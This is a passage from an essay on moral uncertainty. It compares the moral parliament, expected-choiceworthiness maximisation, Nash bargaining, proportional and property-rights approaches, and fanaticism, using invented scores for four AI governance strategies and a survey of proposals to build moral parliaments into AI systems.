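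Deciding each proposal separately also misses opportunities to trade. Suppose the parliament considers four proposals, each favoured by a different standard: an off switch in every large data centre, a ban on making any system's values permanent, free medical AI for poor countries, and a citizens' assembly to review developers. Each would add 10 points on its own standard and subtract 2 on each of the others. Taken one at a time, all four fail, since even the off switch loses by 60 to 40. If all four passed, every standard would gain 10 − 6 = 4 points. The delegates could reach that package only by voting on all four proposals together.

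Newberry and Ord accept that larger bundles soon become too complicated to work through. They consider the failure of transitivity a major theoretical defect and acknowledge that problems like this push people towards MEC. Citing work by Nick Beckstead, they add that intransitivity is almost unavoidable if a method is to resist fanaticism, in which a standard with tiny credence controls the decision because it assigns enormous stakes to it.

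### Why MEC misses compromises

Newberry and Ord's main positive argument for the parliament uses a diagram that plots each option by its scores on two theories, one on each axis. Option A is excellent on the first theory and barely acceptable on the second, and option B is the reverse. Intuitively, an option that scores reasonably well on both would be better than A or B.

MEC has trouble choosing the compromise. Points with the same expected choiceworthiness lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and on the exchange rate between the theories. MEC chooses the first option that such a line touches as it slides in from the top right. If the compromise lies below the straight line joining A and B, MEC chooses A or B whatever the slope. If the compromise lies a little above that line, MEC chooses it only for a narrow range of slopes.

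The worked example shows how narrow the range can be. If only survival and process have any credence, the single project is at (100, 0), the staged regime at (50, 100) and the pause at (85, 60). The pause is above the line joining the first two, which passes through (85, 30). MEC chooses the pause when the credence in survival is between about 0.53 and 0.80. In a parliament, the two sides can make a deal that benefits both and gives the pause the most votes when that credence is between 0.20 and 0.85. This assumes the terms most favorable to the pause, and the delegates might settle on others.

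Suppose that a few powerful states impose the pause on everyone else, which cuts its process score to 25. The pause is now below the line, so MEC will not choose it at any credences or exchange rate. Newberry and Ord treat options in this region as proof that some versions of the parliament differ from every version of MEC. But their preferred version cannot reach the pause either if the delegates care only about expected scores. Moving a vote to the pause reduces the chance of the single project or the staged regime, and any mixture of those two lies on the line, above the pause, so any deal to support the pause would leave at least one side worse off. Delegates who disliked gambling might still accept such a deal, and perhaps the intuition about "barely conscionable" options reflects this.

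### Other methods as voting rules

Newberry and Ord also describe rival methods as parliaments. My favourite theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. My favourite option is approval voting, in which delegates may support as many options as they like but may not vote strategically or make deals. MEC is range voting, in which each delegate honestly scores every option and the highest total wins. Normalization sets the scores delegates may use, such as 0 for the worst option and 1 for the best. The pause's total of 73 is its average score from 100 honest delegates.

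On this view, the parliament's distinctive feature is negotiation. The comparison also brings in an old disagreement among political theorists about the ideal parliament. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the moral parliament might be roughly as hard as "solving the problem of ideal governance".

Small details of a voting rule can change the result. Suppose delegates approve of any option that scores at least 80 on their standard. The pause gets 70 approvals, the single project 40, and the other two 15 each. If the threshold is 50, the staged regime gets all 100 and the pause 85. The four standards don't determine which threshold is right.

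### A parliament in software

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released its *Moral Parliament Tool* in 2024 to let users try such rules on decisions about charity. The user first chooses worldviews. Each has an attitude to risk and a set of numbers from 0 to 1 for how much weight it gives to, for example, animals, future people, justice, or avoiding bad outcomes rather than creating good ones. The tool describes 19 hypothetical projects by who benefits, how large the benefits would be if the project succeeded, and how likely it is to fail or backfire. It then calculates how strongly each worldview supports each project. Finally, the user assigns delegates to the worldviews and picks a method for dividing the budget.

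To see how much the method matters, Rethink Priorities built a parliament from a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. About two-thirds of the delegates were some kind of utilitarian. The delegates compared nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The "my favourite theory" method strongly favoured preventing catastrophes. MEC divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI, each of which has huge stakes on some worldviews. Ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first preferences, chose shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money widely. Two methods that give each worldview its own share of the budget, one with bargaining and one without, spread it most evenly.

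The results also depend on the factual inputs. A tenfold increase in the assumed scale of a fund to warn the public about existential threats made it a favourite under MEC and bargaining, but not under approval voting. Rethink Priorities says its staff found it hard to agree on the numbers, and that deontologists may not fit a model that scores everything by degrees.

Bargains were fairly rare in the tool. Rethink Priorities' supplement *Metanormative Methods* explains that two worldviews with different favourites can usually compromise only on a project that each finds more than half as good as its own first choice. The bargaining method also requires every party to benefit, so the trade between survival and process would fail because fairness loses 5.5 points. Newberry and Ord's delegates can trade without the consent of those who lose.

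A donor can easily compromise by spreading money across projects, and the tool encourages this by assuming that each extra dollar to a project does less good than the last. A government choosing an AI strategy can't devote 40% of the world to a single project and 30% to a pause. It can compromise only through the design of the options, such as a pause with a fixed end date or a joint project with outside inspectors. So the tool's tendency to diversify is weak evidence about what a parliament would do with the four strategies.

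### Parliaments inside AI systems

Some researchers want AI systems themselves to use a moral parliament. An online textbook on AI safety suggests that a system could simulate one representing important moral views or stakeholders. This might adapt to changing values better than fixed rules and make the system's reasoning easier to inspect.

The most informative experiment predates today's language models. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents by trial and error on simple grid versions of the trolley problem. A utilitarian and a deontological theory shared control of each agent. In one version, a trolley is heading for several people, and the agent can do nothing, divert it towards two others, or push a large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory prefers pushing the man and the deontological theory prefers doing nothing, so diverting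 the trolley is the natural compromise.

Ecoffet and Lehman first gave each theory a budget of votes, scaled by credence, and let it learn to vote strategically. The option with the most votes won, with no lottery and no negotiation. The theory with more credence determined the outcome, however slight its advantage, and the agent chose the compromise only through minor glitches in training. The agent sometimes chose it when the theories trained without knowing which opponent they faced. This fits Newberry and Ord's reasoning that delegates who can be sure of winning have no motive to compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman then removed strategy by calculating the votes from each theory's actual preferences, normalized by variance. The agent diverted the trolley whenever the credences were fairly close. But adding a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever choose changed what the agent did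 in other cases, a weakness that strategic voting did not have.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) proposed a moral parliament for language models in *Automated Parliaments*. Delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics each write an answer to a moral question. Each delegate then edits the others' answers to suit its own theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest. The delegates score the edited answers, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. The editing resembles negotiation, but the last step is range voting, so in Newberry and Ord's terms the system is close to MEC.

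Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with human scores for each theory, then asked them to score 20 more. The error was 57.3% lower on average than when the same models gave one overall score per answer. That baseline was weak, since a single number can't match three different human scores and the models gave it without seeing the 40 examples.

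More recent studies of language models in groups are relevant to whether artificial delegates would represent their standards faithfully. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models that judged moral scenarios alone with models that discussed them before rating them privately, and found the groups more utilitarian. If discussion shifts delegates in one direction, a standard can have less influence than its credence warrants. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had two models argue about a verdict for up to four rounds and found that the rules of the exchange affect the judgment, which is the artificial equivalent of the agenda problem. *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a panel of language-model personas that logs every argument and vote. Swapping two personas changed the arguments and alliances even when the final choice stayed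 the same.

A parliament also needs credences, which a designer might try to derive from data instead of choosing them personally. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines moral preferences gathered in simulated situations and proves that a broad class of ways to combine them can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another if everyone prefers it. It compares the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Seats allocated from pooled data could therefore misrepresent the people who supplied it.

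*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) ranks moral theories instead of assigning them delegates. Stakeholders set the ranking, with ties allowed, and the system looks for the plan least likely to give moral grounds for regret, given what the system could have foreseen. The test case is a diabetic who must decide whether to take a neighbour's insulin. The ranking requires no credences, but it cannot represent someone who thinks survival is only slightly more likely than flourishing to be the right standard.

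Each of these studies tests part of the idea, and combining the parts would raise another difficulty. Newberry and Ord admit that real delegates would eventually notice that the lottery never happens, but stipulate that their imaginary ones don't. Designers can't stipulate what a language model knows, and a model that had read about the procedure in its training data might vote as if the option with the most votes wins. A majority would then have no reason to bargain.

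## Bargaining between standards

The moral parliament leaves the rules of its negotiations open. Economists can choose an agreement without describing the negotiation, using a method John Nash published in 1950 for bargaining between people. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies this method to moral theories.

### The formula

This model treats each standard in which the decision-maker has some credence as a player. The players choose among the available options and lotteries between them, such as a coin toss between the pause and the staged regime. If they fail to agree, the result is a fixed outcome called the disagreement point. A standard's gain from an option is the option's score minus the disagreement point's score, both on that standard's own scale.

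The Nash bargaining solution is the option or lottery with the highest product of gains, each raised to the power of the credence, among those that leave no standard worse off than the disagreement point:

N(A) = (CW₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (CWₙ(A) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here d₁ is the first standard's score for the disagreement point, and the other symbols mean the same as in MEC.

Multiplying the gains, each raised to the power of its standard's credence, rewards balance. If two standards have a credence of 0.5 each, an option that gives both 50 points has a product of 50, while one that gives them 80 and 20, the same total, has a product of only 40. If the credences were 0.8 and 0.2, the lopsided option would win with 61. An option that gives any standard nothing has a product of zero, however much the others gain. Splitting a survival standard with a credence of 0.40 into two variants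 with 0.20 each makes no difference, because x^0.20 × x^0.20 = x^0.40, so the method avoids the objection that defeated "my favourite theory".

Nash argued for the version with equal exponents by proving that it is the only formula that meets four conditions. Rescaling a player's scores should not change the agreement. No alternative to the agreement should be better for one player and worse for none. Players in identical positions should get identical results. Deleting an option that the players would not have chosen should not change the agreement. Later economists defended the version with unequal exponents.

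### Adding logarithms instead of scores

The product is highest where its logarithm is highest, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log N(A) = p₁ log(CW₁(A) − d₁) + … + pₙ log(CWₙ(A) − dₙ)

MEC maximizes expected choiceworthiness, while the Nash solution maximizes the expected logarithm of the gain. Doubling a gain from 10 to 20 adds as much to the logarithm as doubling it from 50 to 100. A decision-maker who uses the Nash solution will therefore give up some expected choiceworthiness to avoid leaving any standard with very little.

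The formula also works without a common scale. Multiplying every survival score by 10 raises each option's product by the same factor, 10^0.40 or about 2.5, so the order stays the same. Under MEC, multiplying the survival scores by anything above six changed the winner. Adding a constant to a standard's scores doesn't change the order either, because subtracting the disagreement point cancels the constant.

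This is a drawback for anyone who thinks the standards can really be compared. A person convinced that extinction matters ten times as much as unfairness can't express that in the formula, since the factor of ten drops out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the method does respond to stakes in a narrower sense, when one issue matters much more under a given standard than the other issues being bargained over.

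The scores must also reflect how each standard ranks gambles. A score of 50 has to mean that the standard ranks that option equal to an even chance of scoring 100 or 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that not all moral theories work this way, and say they don't know how to do without the assumption. If the process standard can only rank the four strategies, the formula can't include it.

### Three disagreement points

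In a wage dispute, the disagreement point is what would actually happen if talks failed, such as a strike. Moral standards don't literally negotiate, so they have no factual disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that one should simply pick a disagreement point that makes the method give satisfactory results, and they list several candidates. In the worked example, whose scores and credences are all invented, three of these candidates lead to three different verdicts.

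| Disagreement point | Its scores (survival, flourishing, fairness, process) | Best single option | Best choice if lotteries are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each standard's worst outcome | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Staged regime | 54% pause, 46% staged regime |
| One standard, drawn by credence, decides | 73, 43.5, 33.5, 37.5 | None | 29% pause, 41% staged regime, 30% single project |
| Continued competition | 0, 40, 100, 30 | Continued competition | Continued competition |

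With each standard's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the staged regime is the only single option with a product above zero. Competition scores zero on survival, the pause scores zero on fairness, and the single project scores zero on flourishing and process. The staged regime's product is 58, while a lottery with a 54% chance of the pause and a 46% chance of the staged regime has a product of 65. The lottery's expected scores are about 69 for survival, 77 for flourishing, 33 for fairness and 79 for process.

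A disagreement point based on worst outcomes moves when someone adds a terrible option. If the list includes the covert seizure of power that scores −900 on process, every serious option gains between 900 and 1,000 on process. The differences on process then hardly matter, and the best lottery shifts to about 60% pause and 40% staged regime. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from undominated options, those for which no alternative is better on one standard and at least as good on the rest. If the seizure is worse than the staged regime on all four standards, this rule excludes it. They add that MEC can apply the same rule when normalizing, so the rule doesn't favour either method.

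When the disagreement point is a random draw, one standard makes the decision alone, and each standard's chance of being chosen equals its credence. The expected scores are the same as those from the parliament's opening votes. No single option improves on these scores for every standard, because the pause is worse for fairness, the single project for flourishing, and both competition and the staged regime for survival. The best lottery drops competition and gives most of its share to the staged regime. Process gains 21 points from this lottery, but survival gains only about 2 and fairness about 1. A government following this advice would have to draw lots between the pause, the single project and the staged regime, which lead to very different futures.

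The status quo seems a natural starting point for bargaining, because governments will compete if they don't agree. From that starting point, fairness can block every alternative, because competition is already its best option. Fairness has a credence of 0.15, but it could do the same with 0.01, since credence affects the result only once every standard can gain something. This veto depends on a disputed score. Someone who doubts that a race would bring cheap medicine to the poor might rate the staged regime at 100 for fairness and competition at 90. The staged regime would then be the only one of the four options to beat the status quo on all four standards.

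### Indifference between a compromise and a lottery

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to the kind of caution the formula produces. They describe James, a donor who can divide his money between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. He is unsure which matters more, and each moral theory values every dollar spent on its cause equally. Many people in his position want to split the money. MEC can't justify this, because it recommends giving everything to one cause unless the two are exactly tied. The Nash solution with worst outcomes as the disagreement point does recommend splitting the money in proportion to his credences. But it ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would accept the coin toss.

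The same thing happens with the 54–46 lottery. Imagine a hybrid policy that is certain to score 69, 77, 33 and 79 on the four standards. The Nash formula rates it no higher than the lottery, although the lottery ends in either a full pause, which scores 0 on fairness, or the staged regime, which scores 70. Given how the scores are defined, however, the hybrid and the lottery are equally good by each standard. The method is oddly cautious about the risk of choosing the wrong standard but neutral about every other risk. For example, an option with an even chance of scoring 100 or 0 on all four standards gets the same product as one that is certain to score 50 on all of them.

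### One decision or a package

The verdict can also depend on how the decisions are divided up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has a credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism and 0.5 in common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours giving the money to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality is strongly against killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Each cell below gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

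| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the choices one at a time, the two theories rank the options in opposite orders each time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two theories, two options and worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is always a lottery whose probabilities equal the credences. Jenny should therefore toss one coin to decide whether to kill someone and another to decide where the money goes, which gives both theories an expected score of 0. If she treats the choices as a single decision with four options, the solution is to let the two die and give the money to extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories.

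Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. A "grand world" covers everything the agent will ever decide. It is the most accurate description of a decision, but nobody can work with it, so a practical method should give roughly the same answer for smaller descriptions. MEC does so when the issues are separate under every theory. If the two theories' scores in Jenny's table share a scale, then under MEC she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, whether she decides the issues separately or together.

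A government could end up in Jenny's position. Suppose it decides this year whether to pause AI development and next year whether to give poor countries free medical AI. The pause may matter most for survival and the medicine for fairness. Bargaining over each decision separately produces a lottery each time, while bargaining over both together could produce a pause and free medicine.

Defenders of bargaining have two replies. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines a student who must choose between a career in AI safety and one in international development, and must also decide where to donate. Half a career in each field would probably achieve little in either, so the two sides of her would do better to settle both questions together, with one choosing the career and the other getting more of the donations. Plant thinks such examples show only that planning a life is complicated,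 which is true even for people with no moral doubts.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) proposes a rule for the size of the package, called decisionism. The options should be the plans that the agent can decide on now. Nobody can settle a whole lifetime at once, but Jenny can easily settle both of her choices, so she should treat them as one. The rule works well for Jenny but is less clear for a government, because a legislature can pass one large bill or several small ones, and what it can decide today depends on procedure and on who controls the agenda. The same factors could determine the parliament's result.

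In their 2019 manuscript, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count the problem of small worlds and the method's attitude to risk against bargaining, and tentatively conclude that at least one version of MEC is better. In the published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they instead call it an open question whether bargaining is superior to a version of MEC that sets the exchange rate by normalization.

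### Giving each standard its own share

Some bargaining methods avoid a joint choice where possible by dividing the decision-maker's money and time between the standards in proportion to credence, then using each share as its standard recommends. Plant calls this internal bargaining. In one of his examples, a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian view that prioritizes existential risks, such as those from unsafe AI, and 0.4 in a view that prioritizes the global poor. Internal bargaining sends 60% of the money to existential risk and 40% to poverty. MEC would send all of it to existential risk if this work were hundreds of times more cost-effective on the utilitarian view, and Plant says it would do so even at a credence of 0.01 in that view.

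Kaczmarek and colleagues call the principle Proportionality. They note that donors already act on something like it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for example, describes a similar practice as "worldview diversification". They also question the analogy with factual uncertainty that supports MEC, partly because moral theories may have no shared unit. Although it makes sense to look for the best gamble when one is unsure about the facts, they think a person torn between moral theories should look for the best compromise.

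Dividing resources strictly in proportion to credence in each theory can waste all of them. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the case of Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which wants more happy people to exist, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them. If half her savings pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, the effects cancel out. Suppose that spending everything on a theory's favourite cause is worth 10 to that theory and −10 to its rival, and that spending everything on malaria nets is worth 3 to both. Splitting the money between the two favourite causes is then worth 0 to each. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead let the two sides agree on a contract. The Nash bargaining solution sets the terms, and the proportional split is what happens if they fail to agree. In Jane's case, the solution puts all the money into nets, which is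 worth 3 to each side.

This also gives them an answer to Jackson cases, such as Susan's choice between three drugs. In another such case, someone must choose between saving 10 giraffes, saving 20 canaries, and doing nothing, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. She gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Saving the canaries scores 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's, saving the giraffes scores 10 on both, and doing nothing scores 18 and 9.

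Splitting the bricks between the two shafts would not help, so without an agreement a coin toss decides which theory chooses. The coin toss is worth 15 on Singer's theory and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts alone scores higher on both theories and is the Nash solution. MEC, taking the scores at face value, would instead save the canaries, which averages 12.5 against 12 for leaving the shafts alone. Bargaining selects the safe option only because that option scores slightly higher than the coin toss on both theories. If it had scored 14 on Singer's theory, bargaining would not have selected it, even though it would be just as safe.

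When the theories can't agree on a contract, deciding by lottery can seem grotesque. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that tells her to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 0.9 in one that forbids it. The lottery gives her a 10% chance of having to push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this, with one finding it plausible and another "wildly unattractive". They also suggest letting the theories bargain as if the lottery were real and then choosing the option with the highest chance of winning, much as the moral parliament does. In this case, she would leave the man alone.

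Of the four AI strategies, this alternative selects the staged regime. No single option improves on the draw under every standard, and the staged regime has the largest share of the best lottery, though only 41%. The staged regime scores 50 on survival, the standard with the most credence, compared with an expected 73 from the draw.

### Property rights and trade

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops the idea of separate shares into a market model. Each theory owns part of the decision-maker's resources, and the theories can trade and make contracts. The disagreement point follows from this ownership, since a theory that signs no contract still has its own share to use. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead recommend choosing the disagreement point for its results.

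Lloyd's central complaint about the Nash formula is that it gives theories less money if they are risk-averse. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. If each theory values every extra dollar equally, the Nash formula gives health 60%. Now suppose the health theory is risk-averse, and values a certain 36% of the money as highly as a 60% chance of all of it. If the disagreement point is a random draw for all the money, weighted by credence, health's share falls to about half, because the theory favours a smaller guaranteed share over the risk of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

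To settle prices, he therefore uses Position Maximin, a rule that needs only rankings. Each theory lists its acceptable agreements one at a time, in order of preference, until some agreement is on every list. If the possible agreements are the four AI strategies and all are acceptable, the staged regime is the first to appear on every list. It ranks third on survival, second on flourishing and fairness, and first on process, while every other strategy comes last on some standard. The rule can include a process standard that has no meaningful scores. But credence affects the result only through the disagreement point, and if that point is a random draw weighted by credence, no single strategy is acceptable to all four standards.

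Lloyd addresses the problem of small worlds by also letting theories make contracts about the future. In one example, two theories with equal credence share control of 100 units of money now and another 100 later. One puts the most value on what the money buys now, and the other on what it buys later. If each theory directs half the spending both times, each ends up with 750 points. If one directs all the spending now and the other all the spending later, each gets 1,100. In AI policy, a similar contract might let the survival standard determine safety research during development and the fairness standard determine how the gains are distributed later.

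Such promises don't bind the decision-maker after she changes her mind. Lloyd thinks she should do what the contracts would have required if she had always had her present evidence and credences. Otherwise a theory she had nearly abandoned could still determine her decisions. Working this out means replaying every moral choice she has made. Lloyd concedes that people would need a simpler procedure in practice, but replies that the competing theories are complicated too.

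The market model, which treats moral theories as traders, has trouble with moral inquiry. Plant observes that a theory has a reason to oppose the agent's study of ethics if it expects to lose credence as a result. Lloyd gets a better result by assuming that each theory is certain of its own truth. Every theory then expects the inquiry to vindicate it, so all of them will contribute resources to it. This makes inquiry worthwhile, but only because at least one theory is wrong about what the inquiry will find.

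### Which AI decisions can be split

Money is the easiest thing to split. A foundation with $100 million and the credences in the worked example could give $40 million to research on controlling AI systems, $30 million to work on keeping humanity's long-term options open, $15 million to cheap medical AI and $15 million to citizens' assemblies. A laboratory could similarly divide its researchers' time or its computing power. A single researcher would find this harder, for the reason Plant gives about careers. Contracts still matter when money can be split. If the foundation funded one campaign for a pause and another for faster development, the two would tend to cancel out, and both sides might prefer to pay for quicker safety testing instead.

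The choice between the four strategies can't be split like this, because centralizing only part of AI development would not end the race. A company also can't make 15% of a decision to release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. The length of a pause is an in-between case, because it can take any value from zero to many years.

Because money is divisible, it can still help the standards agree on an indivisible choice. Suppose a government combines the pause with a fund that gives poor and sick people the best medical AI already available, and that this raises the pause's fairness score from 0 to 40. The single project, at 20, then scores worst on fairness. With worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the pause's product is 68 and the staged regime's is 55, so the pause becomes the best single option. The fund would not be enough if the disagreement point were continued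 competition, which would still score 100 on fairness.

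## When one standard takes over the decision

Unlike bargaining, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) takes into account whether more is at stake on one standard than on another, which is one of its attractions. For example, someone who sees a small chance that eating meat is gravely wrong has good reason to give up a slightly tastier meal. But MEC sets no limit on this kind of caution, so if enough is at stake on some standard, that standard settles the choice even for a person who is almost certain it is false. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Makins calls it swamping, and describes it and sensitivity to stakes as "two sides of the same coin".

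### Thresholds in the worked example

In the worked example, which uses invented scores and credences, MEC switches from the pause to the single centralized project when the survival scores are multiplied by more than six. With a multiplier of k, the pause's total is 34k + 39 and the project's is 40k + 3, so they are equal when k is 6.

That is not yet fanaticism, because survival has the highest credence of the four standards. But suppose the decision-maker cuts its credence from 0.40 to 0.01 and raises the others in proportion, to 0.495 for flourishing and 0.2475 each for fairness and process. The totals are now 0.85k + 64.35 for the pause, 0.5k + 66.8 for the staged regime and k + 4.95 for the single project. The staged regime wins when k is below about 7, and the pause wins when k is between about 7 and 396. Above 396, she must choose the single project, although she is 99% sure that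 survival is the wrong standard. The project also comes last on standards with a combined credence of 0.74.

For any credence p in survival, the single project beats the pause once

k > 4 × (1 − p) ÷ p

The 4 is the pause's average lead of 60 points on the other three standards divided by its 15-point deficit on survival. At a credence of one in a million, the threshold is about 4 million. One standard can therefore take over the decision at any credence above zero.

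Any of the standards can take over the decision in the same way. In each row below, one standard has a credence of 0.01, the other three share the remaining 0.99 in their original proportions, and k multiplies the scores of the 0.01 standard.

| Standard held at 1% | Choice when k = 1 | Choice when k is very large | Takeover once k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Staged regime | Single centralized project | 396 |
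| Flourishing | Staged regime | Verified multi-year pause | 7 |
| Fairness | Verified multi-year pause | Continued competition | 130 |
| Process | Verified multi-year pause | Staged regime | 54 |

Flourishing takes over the decision at a factor of only 7 because the pause, which scores best on flourishing, is already close behind the staged regime on the other standards. The threshold therefore depends on how close a standard's best option already is to winning, as well as on the credence in that standard.

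### Where enormous stakes come from

A factor of 396 is modest for survival. Suppose the other standards concern the 8 billion people now alive, while extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later, and each of those lives counts equally. Then k is roughly the ratio of future people to present people, and it exceeds 396 if more than about 3.2 trillion people will be born. At ten billion births a century, that would take 32,000 years, about a tenth of the time our species has existed. If people settle other star systems, the ratio could be larger by many orders of magnitude.

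The stakes of flourishing can be just as large. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the Forethought series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close in value to the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. Linear views, such as total utilitarianism, hold that value grows in proportion to the resources put to good uses, and they are fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's eventual reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. The best uses of resources also probably produce far more value than nearly all the others, so almost all the value lies in futures that use most of the accessible resources in a very specific way.

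Suppose the pause raises the chance of such a future by one in a million. On a linear view, that increase is worth as much as a guarantee of ideal societies across 20,000 galaxies, which far outweighs cheaper medicine for people alive today.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that capping value usually doesn't prevent this, because most capped views are fussy too. If the cap applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is vastly bigger than the part humans can affect, then everything humanity does falls on a tiny, almost straight stretch of the curve, so the view is linear in practice. If the cap applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. If it totals them separately, one part in 10²² of all resources going to something bad could be enough to rule out even a mostly great future. If it subtracts the bad from the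 good before applying the cap, it can be easygoing, but then a very small change in the balance can turn a future as worthless as extinction into a nearly ideal one.

Whether a fussy view has high stakes depends on how a decision-maker compares it with other views. Suppose she compares a linear view with an easygoing one by treating the best feasible future as equally valuable on both. The linear view then has very little at stake in most ordinary choices, because mediocre futures are all worth close to zero on that view. If she instead treats one happy life today as equally valuable on both, the linear view has astronomically more at stake. The size of the future gives the linear view control over her decision only under the second comparison.

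The stakes for survival and flourishing can both grow with the size of the future, in which case the two standards must still be weighed against each other. If k multiplies survival and m multiplies flourishing, then at the original credences the single project beats the pause only when k is greater than 5m + 1. A bigger future that raises the stakes on both standards equally therefore increases the pause's lead, but it also removes the influence of fairness and process, which have a combined credence of 0.30.

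The process standard can take over the decision through absolute prohibitions. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that it is natural to read a theory that forbids an act whatever the consequences as giving that act infinitely negative choiceworthiness. He agrees with MacAskill and colleagues that it would be overconfident to give such theories zero credence, given that Kant and Anscombe defended them. Suppose the decision-maker has a credence of 0.001 that taking control of everyone's future without their consent is absolutely wrong, and she thinks the single project would do this. The project's expected choiceworthiness is then minus infinity for any finite value of k.

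But she may also have a credence of 0.001 that withholding treatment from the dying is absolutely wrong, which gives the pause a total of minus infinity. Once every option might break some absolute rule, MEC can't rank them. If an option also has some chance of being infinitely good, perhaps on a religious view, its total is undefined. One fix is to subtract each option's probability of infinite bad from its probability of infinite good and choose the option with the highest result. She would then pick the strategy least likely to break an absolute rule, and the scores in the table would no longer matter. Baker rejects this fix because it could recommend almost certain, enormous suffering for slightly better odds of infinite good over a guarantee of astronomical but finite good. Surreal numbers, which allow one infinite quantity to be larger than another, also restore comparisons. However,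 any ordinary fraction of an infinite quantity still exceeds every finite number, so the theory with infinite stakes still determines the choice.

### Remedies within MEC

MacAskill and colleagues reply that expected value theory also leads to fanaticism under factual uncertainty, so the problem is not special to moral uncertainty. In Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging", for example, a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet, and even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make it rational to hand it over. MacAskill and colleagues expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too. Baker examines several candidate solutions and doubts that any of them carries over easily.

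A bounded value function has a highest and a lowest possible value. If no standard's stakes could be more than 396 times the others', survival could never take over at a credence of 0.01. But the bound would have to hold for every theory in which the decision-maker has any credence, and total utilitarianism has no bound. Bradley Monton argues that one can always imagine another orphan who would benefit from a decision, and that her well-being matters as much as that of the orphans already counted. A capped version of utilitarianism is a rival theory, and someone who prefers it will probably keep some credence in the original. Suppose the decision-maker splits her 0.40 credence in survival into 0.39 for a capped version, scored as in the table, and 0.01 for an uncapped one. She must choose the single project once the uncapped version's multiplier exceeds 201.

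Baker also considers the argument that we can rule out uncapped theories because every rational person's preferences are bounded and a moral theory simply describes the preferences we ought to have. He replies that a person can reasonably value each extra happy day as much as the last and accept fair gambles for more of them, and that such a person has unbounded preferences. Even if he is wrong, an agent who is unsure whether rational preferences are bounded can't exclude the uncapped theories.

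Another possibility is a risk-averse theory such as Lara Buchak's, which gives less weight to improbable gains. Squaring the probabilities in her theory raises the threshold for the single project from 396 to about 28,600 when survival is at 1%, which postpones the takeover without preventing it. A function that treated every probability below 2% as zero would prevent it, but Yoaav Isaacs points out that such rules would permit accepting a tiny chance of doom in return for a near-certain penny. In the moral case, they would favor a policy that brings a trivial gain on the likelier standards and a catastrophe on a standard with a credence of 0.01. Other critics argue that such rules lead to money pumps or circular preferences.

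Economists usually represent risk aversion differently, by letting each further gain add less utility than the one before. Baker's example feeds choiceworthiness into a function that never rises above 100:

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x ÷ 100)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. In his test case, an agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which the first act scores 10 and the second 5, and a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical theory, on which they score 5 and 1,000,000. MEC favours the second act, by about 15 to 10. Maximizing expected utility favours the first, by 9.97 to 5, and would still do so even if the 1,000,000 were infinite.

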